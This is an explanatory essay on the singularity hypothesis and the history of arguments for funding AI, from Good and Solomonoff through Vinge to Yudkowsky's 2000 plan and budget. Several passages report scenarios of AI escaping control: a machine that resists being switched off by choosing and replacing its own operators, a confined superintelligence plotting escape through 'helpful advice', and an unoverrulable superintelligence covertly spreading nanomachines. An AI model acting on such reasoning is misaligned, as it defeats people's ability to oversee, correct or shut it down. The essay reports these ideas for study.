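# The Singularity and the Case for Funding AI: Singularitarian Arguments and Their Critics

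## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what a funding appeal adds

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast or so deep that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence able to improve artificial intelligence will cause such a period. The term goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded in 1958. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the self-improvement mechanism in the 1960s. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea.

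Academics mostly ignored the singularity hypothesis for decades, but donors did not. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) rejects the hypothesis but says it helped move a large amount of charitable giving from global health to preventing AI catastrophes. A person can believe the hypothesis and still deny that it justifies funding AI work.

### The basic argument

Good's reasoning fits in a paragraph. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke it into premises so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. In plainer words than his, it runs as follows:

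1. People will build a machine that matches human abilities, including the ability to design machines.
2. They will be able to extend the method that produced it, and so get a machine that designs better than any person.
3. That machine can design a better designer than itself, which can do the same in its turn.
4. Unless something stops the machines from using this ability, the sequence leads to superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task.

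The feedback in the third step is recursive self-improvement, in which gains in an AI's ability raise its capacity to make further gains. If the sequence runs quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the singularity as the end state, the explosion as the process and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives it.

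Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. One is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people may learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second step holds for most software, because programmers can nearly always improve it. Chalmers concedes that it does not hold for every route, since copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent.

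Most of the weight falls on the third step. Chalmers calls the assumption behind it the proportionality thesis, meaning that a gain in intelligence brings at least as large a gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. If every generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last, the forty-ninth improvement takes them past a hundred times the starting level. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, a case that Chalmers himself raises. The improvements then go on for ever and the total levels off about 21 percent above the start. (The growth equations, and the evidence on which case is nearer the truth, belong to the later debate.)

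The loop can involve more than a program rewriting itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production. New software shows results soonest and new chip factories take the longest, so an explosion that needed new factories would be slower than one driven by software alone.

Critics often object that there is no single thing called intelligence. Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't need one. It requires some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as curing disease or keeping the peace. He thinks the link is plausible for science and much less obvious for happiness or wisdom. Funding appeals nearly always promise benefits that depend on this link, but machines could become superb programmers without their other abilities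 improving at the same pace.

Chalmers also allows for what he calls defeaters: disasters, a loss of interest in going further, or deliberate prevention. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines could take the next step but choose not to.

### Three meanings of one word

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that began as the Singularity Institute, distinguished three ideas in a 2007 post for the institute and described a modest core and a strong version of each.

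Accelerating change is the idea that technology helps create better technology, so the pace of change keeps rising. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, which would give the twenty-first century some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The strong version of the idea holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive.

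The idea that the singularity limits prediction comes from Vinge (1993). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he took the creation of minds greater than human as the essence of the event and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He reported that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". On a strong reading, this means that nobody can say anything about life after the singularity, because only someone as clever as the new minds could know what they would do. Kurzweil disagrees. He thinks that human powers of abstraction are good enough for meaningful statements about that period, and he makes many such statements.

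The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. Its strong version resembles a nuclear chain reaction in that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the machines reach physical limits.

The modest forms of these ideas support one another, but the strong forms, as Yudkowsky pointed out, contradict one another. A forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both the claim that the period after they arrive is unpredictable and the claim that they would outpace the old trend.

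"Singularity" also has a stricter mathematical sense, in which speed or intelligence goes to infinity. Suppose that machines design computers, and that they double their own speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months. If the pattern continues, the intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. The infinity is physically impossible, and Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, with or without runaway speed.

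What a donation could do depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. In Kurzweil's account, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective, and its growth speeds up, so the effect of one more gift is hard to separate from the trend. If the strong claim that we cannot predict what follows a singularity is true, no fundraiser can honestly promise a good result. A small, early donation has its best chance of mattering in an intelligence explosion, because the values of the first machines in the sequence may, as Chalmers suggests, shape the values of the machines they build.

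### Expecting a singularity and working for one

Vinge expected a singularity and was uneasy about it, writing that he would rather view it from a distance of a thousand years than of twenty. He accepted the hypothesis but was not a singularitarian in the sense that became standard among the activists. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, reserved the name for someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". This made action a requirement, whereas an earlier definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity.

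Writers still use the term "singularitarian" loosely. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singularitarianism* credits Mark Plus with coining it and notes that later writers dropped Yudkowsky's principles. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses it for a set of views about the emergence of artificial general intelligence. The activist sense is the useful one for questions of funding because it identifies the people who think there is something to be done.

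Under Yudkowsky's definition, a singularitarian must want a singularity for humanity as a whole and count another group's success as his or her own. This matters for fundraising because the definition itself gives a singularitarian no reason to favour any particular organisation.

### Four premises of a funding appeal

A funding appeal is an argument that a donor, investor or government should pay for AI work because of the future it would bring. Whoever makes one has to defend four premises on top of the hypothesis:

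1. The outcome is good, or people can make it good.
2. Money changes its date or its quality.
3. This recipient is the right one to pay.
4. The time to pay is now.

Chalmers does not judge whether a singularity would be good overall. He lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the possible harms. He also separates what would be good for a particular person from what would be good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for humans, but some people hold that a world of more intelligent beings would be a better one. Similarly, an investor may earn an excellent return from a project that leaves the world worse off, so a sound case for investing does not show that the outcome would be good.

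The worst outcomes fall under existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is premature extinction.

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a country which banned it would merely let another get there first. He also thought that people set the starting conditions, much as a small push decides how an avalanche begins, though he admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. Both views can be true if funding has little effect on whether the singularity happens and more effect on how it happens.

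Money can be spent to accelerate advanced AI, so that it arrives sooner, or to steer it, so that its arrival goes well. In *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher showed how the choice depends on beliefs that the hypothesis leaves open. People who think that greater intelligence brings better morals have good reason to hurry. Those who think that a machine will probably have goals opposed to human ones, but that careful work could prevent this, have reason to pay for that work. Accelerating and steering may also conflict. Chalmers notes that constraints on the design of AI could slow its arrival, and that financial or military competition pushes developers to ignore such constraints.

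Even a donor who accepts all this has to choose whom to fund. Vinge recommended more attention to projects that use computers to strengthen human intelligence, such as better interfaces and joint human-computer teams in chess tournaments. He thought this was probably an easier route to superhuman ability than pure AI, although he did not want AI research to lose funding. Rivalry can be another reason to care who gets the money. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to block such machines, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first. The strength of an argument from rivalry depends on the evidence that the favoured party would behave better.

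The premise about timing is the easiest to take for granted. Danaher, following Chalmers, holds that a probable and momentous event is worth thinking about now, whether it is a decade or a thousand years away. He treats whether it should be anyone's main preoccupation as a separate question. Thinking about the event now takes little, but a donor who gives today cannot give the same money later, when people may know much more about how the machines work. The fundraiser therefore has to show that waiting would lose something that later donations could not recover.

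### Expected value

Many appeals rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a donor can pay for a health programme that will certainly save 10 lives, or give the same sum to a project meant to make AI safe. She puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 1 in 10, and the chance that her gift would then turn a disaster into a good outcome, saving a billion lives, at 1 in 100,000. The combined chance is 1 in a million. Her gift to the safety project would therefore almost certainly save nobody, but its expected value is 1,000 lives, 100 times that of the health programme.

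If her second figure is wrong and the true chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected value falls to a single life, and the health programme is the better choice. Nobody can reliably tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million here. By contrast, becoming certain that the explosion was coming would only make her original result ten times larger. The result is therefore more sensitive to the premise about influence than to the hypothesis that gets most of the attention. It can also be negative, because a gift that hastens a dangerous machine may be more likely to cause the disaster than to prevent it.

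### Motivated reasoning

People who ask for money usually gain when they get it, so their critics suspect them of motivated reasoning, which means reaching or keeping a belief because one wants it to be true or gains from it. It differs from lying because the person thinks they are following the evidence. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychology, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of arriving at a particular conclusion. A person can have both goals, and the term properly applies when the second dominates. Money can trigger motivated reasoning, and so can a threat to a person's identity, which some psychologists regard as the deeper cause. Someone whose career consists in saving the world from AI may have both money and identity at stake.

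In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) explained that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that favour it, and draw it only if they can assemble a case that might persuade a neutral observer. Students who want to think they will succeed, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures. Because people do not notice that their search was one-sided, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity". A careful argument therefore does not clear its author of motivated reasoning, since motivated reasoning also produces careful-looking arguments.

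The charge is hard to prove, however. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret every existing experiment by suggesting that people drew flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Hutmacher and colleagues still list detecting motivated judgments among the field's open problems. An outsider can't easily tell whether someone founded an institute because the argument was convincing or finds the argument convincing because of the institute. Sceptics also have reputations and comforts to protect. Philosophical Disquisitions remarks that a dose of doom is useful for fundraising, which is a fair point about incentives but doesn't change the probability of doom.

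Kunda describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people judged with less bias if they were told, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them afterwards made no difference. By analogy, forecasts and tests of success that an organisation commits to in advance should count for more than explanations it produces later. Kunda's account also suggests that claims about what a particular gift to a particular recipient achieved deserve the closest scrutiny, because wishes influence beliefs most when facts constrain them least, and hardly anyone can check what would have happened without the gift.

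## The first estimates of cost and value, 1959 to 1993

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, put a price on the intelligence explosion before he gave it that name. The text began as a lecture at IBM in December 1958 and is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed to learn to recognise shapes. Near the end, Good considered how much people should spend on artificial brains, and wrote that the answer depends on guessing the probability of various degrees of success.

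Good himself guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives roughly 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1988. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He predicted that once a good enough machine existed, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", it could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. No explosion had happened by 1988. The machine's suggested cost was a thousand times the $100,000 grant just won by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron. Good attributed that grant to a well-chosen name and a lot of publicity.

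Good said that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass quickly from no very good machines to a great many. He therefore wanted early money to go to simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This is already an argument for funding AI research on safety grounds, though it works only if the simulations don't also bring a machine of critical size closer.

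### "Cheap at the price"

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described a route to the explosion. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms accounted for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would probably cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The result would be an "explosive development in science", by which he meant scientific progress far faster than any before it.

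The economic case depends on exceeding human intelligence. In August 1962 the computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good later conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get far more than human intelligence for double the cost, in which case nearly all the value would come from the second half of the spending.

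Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought the cost would be high because the human cerebral cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, but he added that he might have overestimated it, since electronic components would run about a million times faster than neurons. "It would be cheap at the price", he wrote, but he did not yet say what the machine would be worth.

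He thought there should sooner or later be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

The essay also contains a more modest forecast. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, Good wrote, people might have to settle for machines that were superb at retrieving information and could also translate languages and write uninspired music and poetry. He doubted there was a ceiling, but for decades after 1978 this forecast better described what computers could do. An editor of the volume raised a separate objection, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice,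 but the objection doesn't depend on it.

### A million times Keynes

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the paper that made the idea famous, begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is what later writers call a superintelligence, and its ability to design better machines would set off the "intelligence explosion". People would never have to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

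The proviso is important because Good expected the machine to supply the method for controlling it, so buyers would learn whether they had a safe product only after they had paid for it. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by lukeprog (2012), quotes Good's 1970 argument that people could not simply switch off the power because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and replace them with robots. In the 1970 article, *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good still expected the machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

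Good valued the machine by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who an author named Carter had estimated was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this sum a keynes. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought "it might not be extravagant" to value it at a megakeynes, which is a million keynes, or £100,000 million million.

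On the other side of the account, simulating all the neurons of a man at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, and joked that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine. He concluded that a minute chance of success would justify the expense. The sum is a short one:

break-even chance = cost ÷ value = 0.001 keynes ÷ 1,000,000 keynes = 1 in a billion

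This is an expected-value argument of the kind that later donation appeals use, and it has the same weak point, which is that the machine might have a vast negative value. Good admits in an aside that "the sign is uncertain". The exact size of his estimate hardly matters. The factor of a million is only his sense of what would not be extravagant, but a factor of a thousand would still give a break-even chance of one in a million.

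Suppose a machine that turns out badly does as much harm as a good one does good. If a successful project has a 60 percent chance of turning out well, its average value is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 megakeynes, and the break-even chance of success becomes 1 in 200 million. The investment still looks well worth making. If the chance of turning out well is 40 percent, the average value is minus 0.2 megakeynes. Then no chance of success would justify the money, and the more likely a project is to succeed, the worse it is to fund. Good's calculation shows that a small chance of success is no objection to funding a project, but it can't show that the project should be funded until someone has established whether the average value of success is positive.

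His discussion of the machine's value also did not explain why it had to be built early. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason in a 1988 passage quoted by lukeprog. Moravec agreed that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will come sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of surviving it. If that culture grew fast enough, it might survive forever. This is a reason to have advanced machines before the next great disaster. Whether it is also a reason to hurry depends on how the chance of a disaster in the years gained compares with the danger added by haste, and the quoted passage gives no figure for either.

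Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His description of the machine has held up much better than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that worked in parallel, was trained partly by reward and punishment, and was fluent in ordinary language. He was also realistic about funding. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small", and he expected that what people working closely with computers achieved by about 1980 would attract large grants.

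### Solomonoff's sum

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked since the 1950s on getting machines to learn from data, was more interested in the speed of the intelligence explosion than in its value. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the human community of computer scientists halved the price of computing about every four years. He reasoned that adding artificial computer scientists with the same total capacity would double the pace, so the price would halve in two years.

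If the research workforce went on doubling with each halving of the price, the intervals of 4, 2, 1 and ½ years and so on would add up to eight years. Solomonoff's equations are more careful than this, because they make the growth of the workforce depend on how much people spend. Let *c* be the size of the community, human and artificial, with the human one counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending. Then:

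d*c*/d*t* = *R**x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A**c*

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. *A* is 0.1733, the value at which a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two gives:

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

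The squared term produces the explosion. When *c* is large, a community twice the size grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from a community ten times the size of the human one, the first doubling takes about seven months, the second takes about three and a half, and all the doublings, including these two, take about 14 months.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, 10,000 such machines, his generous allowance for the whole community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then would take *c* to infinity in about 11 years, around 2036. With $100 million a year it would take a little over four and a half years, and with $1 million a year between 21 and 22. In the model, spending a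 hundred times more shortens the wait less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

He did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid as they approach it. Here the doubtful assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper through undiscovered technologies. He claimed only that the community would probably grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. This claim is closer to the original prediction than it sounds, since his equations reach a hundredfold only about six weeks before they reach infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a condition that applies to this final stretch: growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero.

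Solomonoff compared the effect of a hundredfold community to a century of advances, from relativity and aircraft to lasers and computers, arriving in a single year. He hoped the machines would explain the new technologies and predict the results of social policies, but he was not confident people would use the predictions wisely. He cited nuclear energy as a technology that people had handled badly even with decades to think about it.

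Most of Solomonoff's timetable consists of milestones rather than dates. He thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. Five or ten years after that, there might be a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and one that could read almost any English text. Machines now read English, and Ord lists cases of AI finding better training methods and writing code for new AI systems. Both milestones have therefore been reached, at least in part, but without the general theory he expected to come first, and it is too early to check his forecast for 2036.

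### Vinge and the limits of choice

Good had worried that nobody would pay for the machine, but Vinge, speaking at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, thought people would pay whether or not it was wise. He described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, the links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, but three of the four depend largely on better hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, all three would probably fail.

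Vinge also based his dates on the hardware trend. He expected the event within thirty years and said that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for the previous thirty years. (The question of whether forecasters predict what they hope for has been raised most often about Kurzweil.) As Vinge expected, the event did not happen before 2005, and his later limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

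Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen, in more detail than Good or Solomonoff had. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge said, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

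Vinge thought his argument from competitive advantage held even if every government was "in deadly fear" of the singularity. The argument explains well why nobody would give up the early steps, which are profitable and fairly safe, but it is less convincing about the last step. A government that expected the final machine to destroy everyone, including its owner, would gain nothing by building it first. The argument therefore also requires that competitors disagree about the danger or cannot tell which step is the last.

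Vinge thought confinement would not work either. He asked his audience to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner could spend two years planning an escape in about one minute of the masters' time, and would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that set the prisoner free. Designers might instead build rules into the machine's mind, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would then favour versions without them. Vinge complained that Good had grasped the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. That is a fair criticism of Good's famous 1965 passage, but it is less fair to Good himself, because he had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959.

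That left the choice of starting conditions. Vinge had hoped that strengthening human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building pure AI, but he admitted that he could not show this. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying people might create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved through deadly competition, so a mind made from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person. Vinge claimed only that his proposals might give people more options.

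Even the best outcome Vinge could imagine, in which humans become their own successors and live as long as they like, troubled him. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow feeling it could have for the person it had once been. He suspected that the new era would be too different for ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds that stay the same. If so, the scale on which Good measured his megakeynes may not apply, in addition to their sign being unknown.

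## Singularitarianism as a plan with a budget, 1996 to 2001

Vinge thought people could at best choose how the singularity began. In the late 1990s, a few of his readers decided to start it themselves. The most active was Yudkowsky, who first came across the word "singularity" in a passage by Vinge. In November 1996, aged 17, he wrote the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. AI Impacts includes it in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* because he calculated a date in it. He extended the hardware trend, added a simple model of machines that improve their own hardware, and arrived at 2021.

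Within three years, Yudkowsky was setting a target date instead. When someone on a mailing list asked in September 1999 why he expected AI in 2020, he answered in *Re: Singularity?* that other researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005.

Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, an online group of libertarian techno-optimists who wanted technology to free people from human limits. *A double feature on the extropians* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, as members. In March 1999 Yudkowsky started a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to do more than debate. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, limited discussion to "specific efforts and immediate choices". By September he was asking, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), who had founded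 two futurist nonprofits, how they had incorporated and where they had found their first funders. On 1 January 2000, aged 20, he published *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defines the people who would do the work, and *The Plan to Singularity*, which sets out the work and its cost.

### From believer to activist

Yudkowsky's activist definition of a singularitarian rests on four principles.

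The principle called Singularity concerns what a person expects to happen, which Yudkowsky said could be anything from economic growth fast enough to end hunger to a planet rebuilt as computers. He thought that differences between these expectations should have little effect on what people do. That is doubtful for donors, because what a gift can do depends on which kind of singularity is coming.

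Activism means acting to make a singularity more likely. He graded it at 25 percent for helping when a chance turns up, 50 percent for looking for chances, and 80 percent for planning and creating them.

Yudkowsky uses "ultratechnology" to mean that the singularity is a natural event that people bring about by technical means. He counts pressing a button as technology and chanting a spell as magic. He accepts that a singularitarian may privately believe the event will set off Armageddon, but says that anyone whose real aim is Armageddon should use another name. He wanted a strict rule here because he expected publicity to attract cranks.

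Globalism is the requirement to want a singularity for everyone. It rules out someone who hopes to be the first person to copy his mind into a computer, leaving everyone else behind, but it does not require altruism. A person may want to become a god, so long as he thinks everyone else can become one too. Someone who expects the machines to exterminate humanity also qualifies, provided he expects to die with the rest.

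The hope behind the work, which Yudkowsky called Apotheosis, was that every human being could keep growing in mind and character forever, in a world without death, pain or poverty. "It can never be a promise", he wrote, since superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. His definition of a singularitarian did not require this hope. He thought people might share the singularitarian goal even if any superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age.

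Another principle, Independence, redefines the relationship between donor and recipient. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the software. Alice is not Bob's patron and Bob owes her no gratitude, because each of the three is using the others to reach a shared goal. Yudkowsky admitted the idea was controversial. The principle is attractively egalitarian, but it means Alice's donation gives her no special claim to a say in what Bob does next.

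### The race against nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* is for readers who already want a singularity, and its main argument is that they need one quickly. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. He didn't think these were the likeliest dates. He thought they were the deadline for beating nanotechnology, by which he meant machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. The argument goes like this:

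1. Someone will develop nanotechnology, probably by about 2010.
2. Governments and other organisations will rush to make weapons from it, and the war that follows may kill everyone.
3. Only a mind greater than human could reliably prevent this.
4. AI is the only route to such a mind that people can speed up enough.
5. They should therefore build a seed AI, meaning an AI that starts below human level and can redesign itself, before the deadline.

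The dates came from a measure he called "current rate, no singularity", the date a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other major technologies came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. To arrive by 2010, AI would have to come about ten years sooner and uploading thirty, and he thought money could speed up AI more easily than uploading.

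Yudkowsky was least sure about the war, and admitted that he found it difficult to picture how the world would descend into it. His main argument was that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. A fellow list member, Brown (1999), had already objected to his claim that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. Brown pointed out that people at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies nanotechnology, had thought hard about how to avoid "grey goo", in which self-copying machines consume everything around them. This objection is a better answer to the fear of an accident than to the fear of a war, which Yudkowsky considered more likely and more deadly.

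The third step has a different problem, which is that the plan protects against nanotechnology by giving it to a machine that nobody can overrule. In the last stage of the plan, the new superintelligence develops nanotechnology itself, perhaps within a couple of days. Its tiny machines then spread secretly round the world until there are enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. If the superintelligence's goals were bad, it would be at least as dangerous as the war.

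Besides superintelligence, he proposed survival stations in space as a fallback defence. People could start designing them at once, without any AI. The stations might save the species but would not save most of the six billion people then alive.

Yudkowsky rejected the alternative of slowing nanotechnology down, under a principle he called Nonsuppression. If democracies banned nanotechnology, he expected rogue states or terrorists to develop it. He also thought that lawmakers who learned to fear it would go on to regulate AI, and that supporters of different technologies would waste effort sabotaging one another. AI might also need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. But the cheaper computing and better software he wanted from the AI industry would presumably help the designers of molecular machines too, and so bring the deadline closer.

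Another of his reasons for speed was that about 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, a year's delay means some 55 million deaths, a little under 1 percent of the world's six billion people. But for someone who counts only the lives of people already alive, gaining a year is therefore not worth an extra 1 percent chance that everybody dies.

### Choosing between futures

Yudkowsky called the method behind the plan "navigation". It applies expected value to whole futures, and he gave an example without working it through. One action has a 30 percent chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to a singularity. For the other action, the chances are 20 percent and 45 percent. If a singularity is worth *S*, a war is worth −*N*, and everything else is worth zero, the first action is worth 0.5*S* − 0.3*N* and the second 0.45*S* − 0.2*N*. The second is better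 whenever *N* is more than half of *S*, so someone who thinks the war is at least as bad as the singularity is good should accept a slightly smaller chance of a singularity to make the war less likely.

He said he had never used the arithmetic itself but drew lessons from its form, such as judging an action by how far it shifts the probabilities rather than by how large they are to begin with. He also sensibly held that the method is the wrong tool if small changes in the assumptions alter the advice.

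The race argument does not comfortably pass this test. Before he moved the likeliest date forward to 2010, he gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. If it arrived in 2020, it would come no sooner than AI, and most of the reason for hurrying AI would disappear.

### The work and its price

Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any one team to write on a realistic budget, so he planned to get the world's programmers to do most of the work. They would begin with Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, an open-source framework for AI. Programmers could add modules to Aicore for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis. Aicore's first commercial use would be to help people write and debug software. Companies would adopt it to save money, and their profits would attract more programmers and computing power. A research project called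 Elisson would then use everything the industry had learned to build the seed AI, and the institute would run it on its own hardware or a rented supercomputer.

He guessed that Aicore would need about four years to win many users. With a 2010 deadline, that left six years for the rest, and he conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". Even the four years were optimistic. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described the first version of Aicore as "simply an idea".

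A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the core of the work. It would grow in four stages:

| Stage | Funding | What the money would support |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton institute | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to gain nonprofit status, so that the institute could apply for grants and accept donations |
| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one for Flare and Yudkowsky himself for Aicore |
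| Mid-term | About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, a paid evangelist, conventions and perhaps a minimal Elisson project |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Elisson, research in cognitive science, mass publicity and possibly a small nanotechnology laboratory |

He wrote that the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity" with the last of these budgets, but he also called his figures "guesstimates, even with respect to the order of magnitude". If they could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the final stage might cost from $10 million to $10 billion. He had found little information about what nonprofits cost, and one of his few benchmarks was the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997.

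The estimates for getting started were more useful to a donor. He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to begin and that $300,000 would sustain the project for at least three years. He gave the stages no dates because he expected the timing of large gifts to depend on luck. The plan has no equivalent of Solomonoff's equation for how much sooner extra spending would bring the explosion.

Yudkowsky said that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the singularity if they had unlimited time. Money for a larger team would only speed up the work, so the argument for the largest budget depends almost entirely on the nanotechnology deadline.

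### Who should pay, and what to tell them

Yudkowsky rejected venture capital, the obvious source of money for a Silicon Valley software project in 2000, mainly because it was slow. Founding a company takes years and usually fails, and he predicted that by the time this one had gone public and could start on the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". Investors would also insist on owning the software, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He thought that was a bad trade. He also doubted that an investor would accept a company whose purpose was to end the human condition and whose profits were a side effect.

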